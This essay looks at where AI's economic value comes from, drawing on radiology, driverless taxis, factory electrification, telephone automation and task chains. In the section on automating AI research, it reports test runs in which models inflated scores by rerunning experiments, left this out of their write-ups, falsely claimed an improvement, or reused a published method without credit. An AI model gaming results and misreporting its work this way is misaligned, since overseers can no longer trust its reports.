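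Hill and Stein counted 61,638 new protein structures from 2017 to early 2024, after removing duplicates, or about 8,500 a year. At $100,000 each, they cost $850 million a year, so Jumper's estimate implies a saving of roughly $40 million to $80 million a year. This leaves out the new research that AlphaFold made possible, which may be far more valuable. Investors are betting that it will be. Isomorphic Labs (2026), the company Hassabis founded to design drugs with AI, raised $5 billion in November, though its first drugs have yet to enter clinical trials.

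### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. Some look for possible tumours or move urgent scans up the queue, and others measure organs, sharpen images or help to draft reports. Meanwhile, the college calls the shortage of radiologists a crisis, and some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month.

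The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to an economist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez for *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. A survey by the medical publisher Medscape put their average pay at $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. A recruitment site counted 7,469 open radiology posts in May 2026, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days.

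Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about image analysis. *Chicago Booth Review* agrees that he was right about the technology and wrong about the job. This is a little generous, because a long list of programs that each detect a single finding does not amount to software that reads scans better than a doctor. Hinton also made a claim about the job when he told people to stop training for it. If medical schools and hospitals had listened, the shortage would be worse today.

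The radiologist shortage is weak evidence about what happens when machines take over a task, because Langlotz's estimates suggest that detection programs have taken over little of this one. Radiologists are busier mainly for other reasons, including an ageing population and wider health insurance. Each radiologist handles about 80% more cross-sectional scans than ten years ago, because the number of scans has nearly doubled while the number of radiologists has grown by 10%.

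Payment rules also protect the job. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, so a hospital that let software clear normal mammograms without a physician would lose that income. If the rule changed, radiologists' pay could fall even without layoffs. *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026) reports that Wendie Berg, a physician, has warned of such shifts because employers increasingly pay breast radiologists by the amount of work they bill. If software cleared half of all mammograms, as Langlotz assumed, a radiologist on such a contract would bill for half as many unless volumes doubled. Mammography is therefore a better place to look for displacement than radiology as a whole.

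### Driverless taxis

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, best fits the usual account of automation because its cars do a task that a paid driver would otherwise do. A phone app had already taken over bookings and fares.

By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). If a human driver gives two rides an hour for 40 hours a week, that is the work of about 6,000 full-time drivers. At an assumed $20 a ride, annual revenue would be about $520 million, before the cost of the cars, remote staff and many years of development. The driver and revenue figures are only guesses at the scale of the business, and the number of rides does not show whether Waymo makes a profit.

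The safety record is the more impressive result. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company made this comparison itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable, but an error in that choice would have to be very large to erase a gap of this size. There is too little data for a firm comparison of deaths. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only three or four over the same distance.

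Waymo chose the roads where its cars drove these miles, and the cars can have trouble on different roads. On November 11, 2026, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no cars collided, but it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, while city rides continued. By the end of the month, the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, November 2026).

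Freeway driving is usually simpler than city driving. The difficulty here came from a temporary arrangement of closed lanes and police cars, which a human driver would usually understand at once. So even in a single task such as driving, a system can handle ordinary cases better than people and still fail in unusual ones. Waymo can avoid certain roads and still have a large business, but a company that wanted to replace all professional drivers would have to handle those roads too.

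### What the successes have in common

Hassabis said a problem suits AI when it has an enormous number of possible answers, a clear measure of a good one, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator. Protein folding had all three, including decades of public data and a competition with an agreed score. Commercial value also depends on how easily someone can catch a mistake and how many times one system can be used.

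| System | Measure of success | Data | Who catches a mistake | Reach of one system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising and product matching | A click or a purchase | Every visit to the site | The customer, who ignores a bad suggestion | All of the site's visitors |
| AlphaFold | Distance from the true structure | About 170,000 laboratory structures | Laboratories, with a confidence score to guide them | More than 200 million proteins |
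| Radiology software | Agreement with expert labels | Images that each company must collect and label | A radiologist, on every scan | Usually one finding in one kind of image |
| Driverless taxis | A trip without a crash or violation | Miles on the road | Nobody in the car, so the system must be right | The roads where the company operates |

Bresnahan gives the most weight to mistakes. Modern AI is statistical, so it will sometimes be wrong, and this limited its first valuable uses to cases where little is at stake. If Amazon shows a shopper four products and none of them is right, the shopper picks something else. Where more is at stake, somebody has to invent a way of working that reduces the damage, which takes time. Carol Corrado, an economist at the Conference Board who spoke on the same panel, described an example at the engineering company Siemens. Software first advised factory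 workers when to adjust a machine. Siemens compared its advice with what the workers did, and let it make an adjustment by itself only after it had proved right 99.9% of the time, which took years.

In radiology, checking the software's output takes up much of the time it saves, since a doctor has to look at the image anyway. Checking also requires skill that using the software could erode. Wu (2026) points out in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that people cannot safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong.

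Data helps explain why there are so few big winners. Corrado observed that a company can copy a competitor's software fairly easily but has to build up its own data, which is expensive. AlphaFold spread to more than two million researchers within a few years partly because the data behind it and its predictions were free.

### Counting only the winners

Any list of famous narrow systems is biased toward successes, because success made them famous and companies seldom publish the results of projects they abandon. Suppose 100 firms each spend $1 million on a narrow tool, and ten of them get back $8 million each while the other 90 get nothing. The ten successes would make excellent case studies, but together the 100 firms would have spent $100 million to get back $80 million. The cases above don't show whether narrow systems have produced a gain or a loss overall.

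The successful firms were also unusual before they adopted AI. Bresnahan noted that they were already large, profitable and almost entirely digital, and that even the less spectacular 6% had mostly gone through a digital transformation first, rebuilding their operations around computers and data. A factory or a law firm with paper records would have to pay for that transformation too, so Google's returns are a poor guide to what an ordinary firm could expect.

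Self-reported results add to the bias. On the same panel, Michael Rosenbaum, the founder of Arena Analytics, described software that picks out people likely to become excellent software engineers after training. They had earned an average of $25,000 a year in their previous jobs, and five years later they earned $98,000. The increase is striking for a tool with one narrow purpose, but he gave no figures for similar people the software had not chosen, so some of it may be due to the training, or to ambition that would have raised their pay anyway. Bresnahan replied that he wished there were another 200 such companies. His point was that prediction has useful applications well beyond advertising, but too few people were finding them.

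A list drawn up in 2026 can also undercount successes that take a long time. Drug development usually takes 10 to 15 years, so a project that began with an AlphaFold prediction in 2021 would not normally produce an approved drug before the 2030s.

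## The case that value comes from redesigning the whole system

The narrow systems that paid off fastest mostly went into businesses that already ran on computers. An online shop could install a better program for choosing products and leave its warehouses and staff as they were. Another view is that such cases are exceptions because most tasks are interdependent. The value of one task, or the best way to do it, depends on how people do the others. A machine added to an old process therefore achieves little until the firm rebuilds the process around it. The usual evidence for this view is the electrification of American factories.

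### Electric motors in old factories

In a factory of the 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how it turned long metal line shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the line shafts to shorter shafts, and more belts connected those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the overhead shafts and belts turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use. If a line shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped until someone repaired the shaft.

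Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. They began by replacing the steam engine with a large motor and keeping the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms.

Group drive followed in the 1890s. Engineers divided the machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a much shorter shaft, so one workshop could run while the others were idle. Shafts no longer had to line up across the building, which gave architects more freedom. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with workshops in six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to drive from a single engine.

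Unit drive gave every machine its own motor. By 1904 most observers expected nearly all large tools to adopt it, but it became the usual arrangement only after the First World War. In 1926 a General Electric engineer still recommended group drive for many purposes.

Group drive typically cut a factory's coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production, so total costs fell by less than 1%. The larger gain came from rearranging the work. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. If output rises by 25%, the cost of the building, machines and labour per item falls by a fifth.

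With no shafts in the way, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled shorter distances. Overhead cranes could reach any part of the floor. Rooms were cleaner and better lit, and operators could change a machine's speed without stopping to move a belt. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power. These reports came from firms that had chosen to electrify and were telling engineers about it, so their gains were probably larger than average.

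The national figures that Devine compiled also show a long delay:

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | Just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | Just over 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | About 78% | 322 | 75 |

In the twenty years to 1919, electric motors came to supply over half of factory power, but output per hour rose by only 28%. It rose by 72% in the next ten years. Output per unit of capital had been falling for decades and then rose by about half.

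The change was also unusually broad. David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. It sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, and output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that electrified most.

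Electricity was not the only cause, however. David and Wright give nearly equal weight to the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than they had been ten years earlier. Employers became choosier, and workers changed jobs less often. Henry Ford's moving assembly line was spreading at the same time. In *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982), a longer version of his study, Devine also cites the historian Alfred Chandler's account of large companies run by salaried managers, which matured in the same years. The timing is consistent with the redesign argument, but also with several other explanations.

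### Why the old factories survived

The economist Paul David made electrification a standard comparison for computers, which by the late 1980s were common in offices but had done little for measured productivity. In a 1990 article that Pethokoukis quotes in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (2023), David wrote that electrification had been delayed mainly because it was unprofitable to replace factories that still worked.

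Suppose an old belt-driven factory costs $100 per item to run. A new electric factory would cost $80 per item to run and $30 per item to build. Switching would mean spending $110 per item instead of $100, so the owner keeps the old factory. A firm without a factory has to build one either way. If a belt-driven factory also costs $30 per item to build, the firm would spend $130 per item with belts and $110 with electricity, so it builds the electric one. Electrification could therefore spread only about as fast as firms built new factories, and firms invested heavily in the 1920s.

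Other parts of the system also had to change first. Toolmakers built their machines to run from belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their products for individual motors. Unit drive needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Small manufacturers could rarely afford a power plant, so they had to wait for electric utilities. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, but by 1919 utilities supplied 57% of it. According to David, architects and engineers also had to work out the details in many kinds of factory before enough of them knew how to design an electrified one.

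### Ninety years to automate the telephone exchange

Connecting a telephone call was a single, well-defined task, with no heavy machinery to rearrange. An operator took the caller's request and plugged a wire into a switchboard to join the two lines. Almon Strowger invented a machine to do this in 1889. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, and closed its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978.

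Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, ask why this took so long for a company with plenty of capital, capable managers and its own equipment factory. For the first thirty years, part of the reason was that the machines were not good enough. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. The company began to recommend it only around 1917, and then only for large cities with several exchanges.

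The rest of the answer is that AT&T had organised nearly everything else around its operators. Operators timed calls, wrote the billing tickets, looked up numbers and helped callers who had trouble, and the company needed new ways to do all of this without them. Exchanges needed new equipment and wiring, and sometimes a new building. Customers needed new telephones and directories, and AT&T used newspapers, radio, cinema previews and live demonstrations to teach them to dial. Costs shifted from wages to machinery, which changed the case for the prices AT&T charged, and regulators had to approve any new prices. In smaller cities that switched to dialling, local telephone companies cut their operators by nearly half but hired more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers.

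Telephone numbers also had to be adapted for dialing. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but a dial had no names on it. AT&T printed letters beside the digits so that callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange. Feigenbaum and Gross think dial service might have been impossible without this change.

They also built a model to explain why a firm might reject a machine that does its task more cheaply. The firm has several activities, such as billing and customer service. Each activity combines a task of its own with one task that they all share, as AT&T's activities shared call switching. A machine saves an amount *s* on each task. The firm also gains an amount *b* when it does an activity's two tasks by the same method, either both by hand or both by machine, because the two then fit together. Suppose an activity would cost $100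 without this benefit, *s* is $15 and *b* is $20:

- All by hand: 100 − 20 = $80
- Only the shared task automated: 100 − 15 = $85
- Both tasks automated: 100 − 15 − 15 − 20 = $50

Automating only the shared task makes things worse whenever *b* is larger than *s*. A fully automated system is much cheaper to run, but a firm with ten activities must pay for eleven machines instead of one, and it needs a large market to recover that cost.

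Size mattered even more for telephones. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so one with 1,000 subscribers has about half a million, and one with 45,000 has more than a billion. Manual service therefore became much harder to run as a city grew. Among the cities Feigenbaum and Gross studied, 98% of the 50 largest had at least begun changing to automatic service by 1940, compared with 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of the rest. Santa Catalina had only about 2,000 residents when it changed over.

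So redesign explains some of the first thirty years, while the last sixty fit the fixed-cost argument better, that a machine is worth its cost only where there is enough work for it. One exception is that small independent companies installed Strowger's switches early in some rural exchanges, because they found it hard to provide manual service around the clock.

AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, which may have slowed it down. But Feigenbaum and Gross point out that regulators let the company raise prices to cover new equipment, and that the change took 64 years in Britain and 79 in Australia, where state postal services ran the telephones. Those services also faced little competition, however, so the comparison cannot show how fast rival companies would have moved.

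### Point solutions and system solutions

In their 2022 book *Power and Prediction*, the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb distinguish two ways of using AI. A point solution improves one task and leaves the surrounding work unchanged. For example, a bank already has to approve or refuse each card payment, and software that spots fraud improves that decision.

A system solution creates value only if the firm redesigns the work around it. One example is an online shop that sends customers goods before they order anything. The shop might use much the same kind of prediction software that now recommends products, but it would also need a cheap way to collect whatever people did not want. The software in the two cases may differ only in accuracy, so whether something is a system solution depends on how it is used and has little to do with whether the technology itself is specialised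 or general.

Older technologies differed in how much else had to change for people to get the full benefit. A washing machine replaced hand laundering without much change to the rest of the household. Barcode scanners, which shops adopted in the 1970s, replaced some work at the checkout, but to benefit fully, shops also needed inventory software, new packaging from suppliers and staff training.

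This kind of follow-up work is typical of general-purpose technologies such as electricity. David and Wright report the four criteria that Lipsey, Bekar and Carlaw proposed for these technologies: a lot of room for improvement, a broad range of uses, a place in many products and processes, and strong complementarities with other technologies, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. David and Wright worried that economists were applying the label too freely, perhaps to more technologies than could each have caused a revolution.

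In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), David wrote that such a technology requires changes including new equipment, skills, forms of organisation, regulations and habits. He expected these changes to take decades and warned that the early effects could be negative, because firms spend money on ideas that fail while their old assets lose value.

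A technology can be general-purpose without having general intelligence. The motor on a lathe only turned the lathe, and people still operated the machines in the electrified factories of the 1920s. If AI follows the same path, it could create very large gains without being able to do most work, but only after firms spend years reorganising.

### Chains of steps

Office work has no shafts or belts, so it is less obvious why a firm would have to reorganise it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, by Demirer and colleagues, gives one reason. Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If an AI system only drafts the report, she has to explain the task and check the result. She still does each only once if the system finds the data, builds the analysis and drafts the report in one run, which Demirer and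 colleagues call a chain.

A longer chain is also more likely to fail. If one attempt takes *t* minutes of a person's time, and the system completes each step correctly with probability *q₁*, *q₂* and so on, the expected time is:

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

The person starts again whenever the result is wrong. It may be worth giving the machine a step that the person does better, because having her do it would add another handover. This can go against the usual rule that a machine should do only the steps it does more cheaply than a person.

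Suppose a job has five steps, and each takes a person 60 minutes by hand. An AI system can do any of them, but each handover costs 50 minutes of her time, 20 to explain the work and 30 to check it. Her total time depends on which steps the system does and how reliable it is:

| Steps the AI system does | Her time if the system is always right | Her time if it gets each step right 80% of the time |
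|---|---|---|
| None | 300 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Step 3 | 290 | 303 |
| Steps 1, 3 and 5 | 270 | 308 |
| Steps 2, 3 and 4 | 170 | 218 |
| Steps 1 to 4 | 110 | 182 |
| All five | 50 | 153 |

With a perfect system, automating one step saves ten minutes, and each adjacent step after that saves a full hour. Automating three adjacent steps therefore saves more than two hours, compared with half an hour for three scattered ones. At 80% reliability, automating all five steps cuts the time for the job roughly in half, but automating any single step wastes time, so a firm that tested the system one step at a time would conclude that it was useless.

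Progress can also seem to stall and then jump. In this example, a system that gets each step right 60% of the time saves no time in any arrangement. At 70%, the best arrangement saves about 50 minutes, and at 80%, almost two and a half hours. Demirer and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why better AI may have little effect until it is good enough to make a new arrangement worthwhile, and then a sudden one. They also cite research on US Census data by McElheran and colleagues in which firms' productivity fell at first when they adopted AI.

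The most important assumption is that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking one step. That is plausible if mistakes are obvious in the final result. But if the system picks the wrong data early on, the finished report may still look sensible, and the data scientist would have to go back through the earlier steps to find the mistake. If she needs 30 minutes to check each step, using a reliable system for all five takes 170 minutes of her time instead of 50. Longer chains still help, but each extra step saves her 30 minutes instead of 60.

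Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in real work. They combined the Department of Labor's task lists with people's ratings of AI exposure and Anthropic's records of what people use Claude for, and had a language model put each occupation's tasks in working order. They found three patterns:

- The steps that AI does tend to sit next to one another.
- Among occupations with similar exposure, AI does a smaller share of the steps where the exposed steps are more scattered.
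- A similar step is more likely to go to AI in an occupation where AI also does the neighbouring steps.

The first pattern could arise simply because neighbouring steps are similar, so that AI is good at all of them or none. The third is harder to explain that way, because it comes from comparing similar steps in different occupations. All of this depends on the language model having put the tasks in the right order.

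For the same reason, AI might help a lecturer more than a tutor. A lecturer does background research, drafts slides and collects examples in one block before class, while a tutor does similar things during a conversation with a student and so has no long run of steps to hand over to AI.

### Learning from the rest of the job

Handovers are one reason the first few automated tasks may add little. Another is that doing one task can make a person better at the next. Trammell (2026), in *Workflows and Automation*, suggests this is partly why employers hire people for whole jobs instead of paying them by the task.

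*The import of cross-task productivity* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who spends half her time writing code and half debugging it (finding and fixing mistakes). If a language model writes all the code, she might expect to save half her time. But she knows her own code better than the model's, so debugging the model's code may take longer. If she normally spends four hours on each task and debugging takes 50% longer, her eight-hour job takes six hours. If debugging takes twice as long, she saves nothing.

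If a later model can also do the debugging, the job takes her no time. The second half of the automation then saves six to eight hours, compared with two or none for the first. Economists call this pattern convex, because the gain from each additional task grows as firms automate more of them. In *Workflows and Automation*, workers may keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, because the practice helps them with the rest. The pattern could continue beyond one job if machines can learn from experience across a wider range of tasks than any person does.

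This argument applies only where doing one task helps a person learn something useful for the others. Someone who answers customers' emails and orders office supplies probably learns little about one from doing the other, so a firm could automate either on its own. Even in programming, the size of the effect depends on how much harder it is to debug code someone else wrote, and that could change as models get better at explaining their work or make fewer mistakes.

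### Technologies that spread without redesign

Some very successful technologies needed almost no reorganisation, and Feigenbaum and Gross list several themselves. Farmers adopted hybrid corn quickly wherever it suited local conditions, because they could sow it without dramatically changing how they farmed. Vaccines and antibiotics spread rapidly in the mid-twentieth century and greatly improved public health, with little change to doctors' practices. Fraud detection is a more recent case.

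Supporters of the redesign view can answer that these technologies affected tasks with few links to others. This answer is reasonable but risks becoming circular. If economists call a task interdependent only after seeing that firms were slow to automate it, the theory can explain any delay. They need a way to judge interdependence beforehand. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest looking for tasks that have become bottlenecks because many other activities pass through them, as telephone calls passed through the switchboard. Demirer and colleagues calculate how scattered the AI-suited steps in a job are, which makes it possible to predict which jobs AI will change least.

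Historians have written a great deal about electrification and telephone switching partly because both were puzzlingly slow, while few people ask why farmers changed their seed so quickly. The two slow cases show that redesign can delay the gains from a technology by decades, but we can't tell from them how often this happens.

### Can AI pay for its own reorganisation?

In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that AI will take decades to have a large economic effect, just as earlier general-purpose technologies did. He quotes Andrew McAfee, who expects generative AI to spread faster because people can reach it over the internet and use it in ordinary language. Hanson replies that creating economic value with AI takes much more than easy access and use, and that many firms have found it hard.

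A reader responded that AI might one day do the reorganising itself, though he thought this was a long way off. It is closer now that AI agents can finish long software tasks by themselves. The less a new system costs, the sooner it makes sense to replace an old one. In the factory example, the owner kept the old building because a new one cost $30 an item to build. If it cost $15 an item to build, the new factory's total cost would be $95 an item, and she would replace the old one immediately.

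How much this helps depends on what has to change. An AI agent working for AT&T in 1919 might have redesigned the billing system, drafted the new directories and written the lessons on dialling. It could not have built an exchange or granted regulatory approval, and customers would still have had to get used to dialling. A modern insurance company has far less to rebuild physically than a telephone company did, so AI could speed up its reorganisation much more. But an agent would still need to know how the company works, including arrangements that nobody has written down.

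Demirer and colleagues make a similar distinction when they discuss handing work from one employee to another. AI can draft the message and summarise the work so far, but some of the handover depends on personal relationships and unwritten knowledge, which their model treats as a fixed cost. If AI greatly reduced the total cost of handovers, they would expect workers to specialise more, because work would be easier to divide.

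Faster handovers between people and machines would also weaken the case for redesign. If the person in the five-step example spent 10 minutes on each handover instead of 50, automating one step would save 50 minutes, and automating three scattered steps would save two and a half hours. Firms could then automate one task at a time, as the adoption rule suggests, and still get most of the benefit. General models may help here because one model can carry out several steps in a row, while a person may have to move results between tools from different vendors. But firms can also link specialised tools with ordinary software, so long chains do not always need a general model.

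## The case that most value will come from general automation

The third view is that most of AI's value will come from doing ordinary work across the whole economy, so its value depends on how wide a range of work it can do. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue for this view in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, and they disagree with the heads of several AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have described a future in which the main benefits come through science, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has said AI's largest effect will be on scientific progress.

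They accept that a system that could do all research and development (R&D), and was used only for that, would be highly valuable and would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But they think the same system would be worth more doing everyone else's work, and that companies would mostly use it that way.

### What research has added to growth

Output per hour worked in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and total factor productivity by about 0.8%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 percentage points a year to private R&D. Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 points for public R&D, because Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute a quarter of the growth in total factor productivity to it. The sum, 0.4 points, is 21% of the growth in output per hour, hence Erdil and Barnett's figure of about a fifth. It is also half of the growth in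 total factor productivity, so R&D looks more important by that measure.

Most of the remaining growth in output per hour came from capital deepening, which the figure of a fifth excludes from research's contribution. That understates the contribution, since firms buy more equipment partly because someone has invented better equipment. In the standard growth model, capital eventually grows in step with output. If labour accounts for 0.6 of output, as Erdil and Barnett assume, each point of total factor productivity growth then raises output per worker by 1/0.6, or about 1.7 points. Research would then have contributed about 0.67 points a year, or 35% of the total, which is well over a fifth but still a minority.

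Their other evidence is current spending. The United States spends about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on private R&D. It spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They reason that anyone who wants to create the most value should automate whatever costs the most. This extends the argument for automating the most profitable tasks first to the whole wage bill.

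The argument is stronger for revenue than for value. Much of the benefit of an invention goes to competitors and customers. That gives a company less reason to pay for AI that does research than for AI that does its accounts, but the benefit still counts toward total value. Erdil and Barnett reply that even if R&D caused all growth in total factor productivity, published estimates imply that 1% more research spending raises output by about 0.3%, half the effect of 1% more labour. A government competing for military advantage might also automate research on chips and weapons first, even if that adds little to growth.

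### Whole research jobs

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will automate science before it automates everything else. They went through the Department of Labor's list of 14 tasks for medical scientists and judged that six need only abstract reasoning, such as writing a grant application. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks. The others involve preparing tissue samples, running laboratory equipment, handling toxic material safely or directing long studies. They also had GPT-4.5, a language model from early 2025, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and it classified many as needing more than abstract reasoning. They conclude that by the time a machine can do all of this, it will be able to do most other jobs too.

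This is good evidence that AI will not soon replace a whole medical scientist, but weaker evidence about the order of automation, because companies can use AI for the reasoning tasks long before it can do the rest. AI research is also a special case because it involves no tissue samples and few regulations. The researchers are expensive, so replacing them saves a lot of money even if the AI is costly to run. Most of their experiments can fail without harm as long as a few succeed, and AI companies know the work and own years of records from it.

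Automating AI research could also speed up AI research itself. Better algorithms would let the same computers run more AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. Erdil and Barnett think such a loop would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. But researchers also need computing power for experiments, and the more essential that is, the sooner the loop stalls. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, which measures how easily more of one makes up for less of the other, is about 0.7. They calculate that with a similar value for AI research, the loop would stall before software became ten times as efficient. They know of no good estimate for AI research itself, though, and AI could ease the shortage of computing power by designing better chips as well as better software.

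By October 2026, Epoch AI had directly tested whether AI could carry out an AI research project from start to finish (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave two models 3,000 hours each of computing on specialised chips and asked them to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model. It compared their techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The technique from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, though the model reported that it did.

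Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both wrote in their working notes that this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up left the reruns out, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. A person therefore had to check everything, which removes much of the saving.

Newer models had an advantage because their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the published method without mentioning it. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 fell short of the original when the researchers gave it the paper. So the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one. The test covers a single invention, and Owen and Bye expect scores to rise quickly, but the results fit Erdil and Barnett's view that doing part of a research job is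 much easier than doing all of it.

### The drop-in worker

Firms can take a long time to reorganise around a machine that does one task, as the last section described. A system that could fill a whole role might spare them much of this reorganisation. Supporters call such a system a drop-in worker, because a manager could give it the same assignments as the previous employee and judge the results in the same way.

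Suppose a firm has ten clerks who each cost $60,000 a year. Narrow tools could do 60% of their work, saving $260,000 a year after running costs of $100,000. But the firm must first spend $1 million on new software and procedures so that four people can do the remaining work, and it takes about three years and ten months to recover that money. A general system that does a clerk's entire job for $30,000 a year would save slightly more, $300,000 a year across all ten jobs, and the firm could start with one job, see what goes wrong and stop if necessary.

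This works only if the system does the entire job. If it does 90%, somebody has to find the other 10%, do it and combine it with the rest, so the firm is again paying for handovers. The benefit would then arrive late and all at once, when nobody has to complete the system's work.

Current systems are below that point for most jobs. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer tasks, and takes roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Progress is fast, but a clerk who failed that often would need constant supervision. Hong and colleagues found much the same at Epoch, on tasks that included graphic design and planning research projects. Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, had earlier tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task, though he forecast that this would change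 by the end of the decade.

The history of electric power raises a different problem. Replacing a steam engine with one large motor was an easy drop-in change, but the bigger gains came later, from rearranging the factory. A drop-in AI worker saves wages, which matter far more than coal did. But a job designed for one person working days is probably a poor fit for AI that can work all night and that a firm can copy a thousand times. Drop-in workers might therefore spread quickly, while much of the gain goes later to firms that redesign their work around them.

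### Narrow AI in research

How much could AI speed up research if it did only some of the tasks? Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of tasks that people or machines perform. A laboratory divides its budget among them to make the fastest progress. If r is the output on each task, the rate of progress is proportional to:

(average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

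The number θ (theta) sets how severe the bottlenecks are. At θ = 1, the formula is an ordinary average, and extra output on one task makes up for less on another. At θ = −1, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, it is a harmonic mean, in which the weakest tasks count most. If two tasks each start with an output of 1 and the output of one grows without limit, the ordinary average also grows without limit, but the harmonic mean stays below 2.

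With θ = −1, making some tasks free and unlimited speeds up progress by a factor of 1 divided by the square of the share of the original budget that went to the other tasks. Laboratories spend roughly a third of their budgets on things other than labour and two-thirds on labour, so if every existing machine became infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. Moving the freed money to the work people do would alone give a factor of 1.5. The other factor of 1.5 comes from using unlimited machine work to replace some of the human work.

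| What becomes free and unlimited | Share of the original budget still needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the work machines already do | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| All of the work machines already do | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| All of that, and a quarter of human research tasks | 1/2 | 4 |
| All of that, and half of human research tasks | 1/3 | 9 |
| All of that, and 90% of human research tasks | 1/15 | 225 |

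How many tasks a machine can do matters much more than how well it does a few of them. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to take over a little more than half of human research tasks, however good it was at them. If it took over 80%, it would only need to be about ten times as productive as today's machines. Jones says AlphaFold was a huge gain on one important step of drug design but has not sped up the whole process very much. He gives a second example from economics, his own field, where a computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix for a statistical analysis that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists haven't come to understand the economy thousands of times faster.

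The value of θ comes from a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Jones, which covered hundreds of fields, found bottlenecks in all of them, and estimated a θ of about −1 in the typical one. The study measured what happens when the people on a team differ. Jones assumes that machines follow the same pattern, which is plausible, though nobody has measured it directly. The result also depends on the field. Pure mathematics and software design are almost entirely thinking, so a system that thinks well could speed them up greatly, whereas particle physicists would still have to wait for accelerators.

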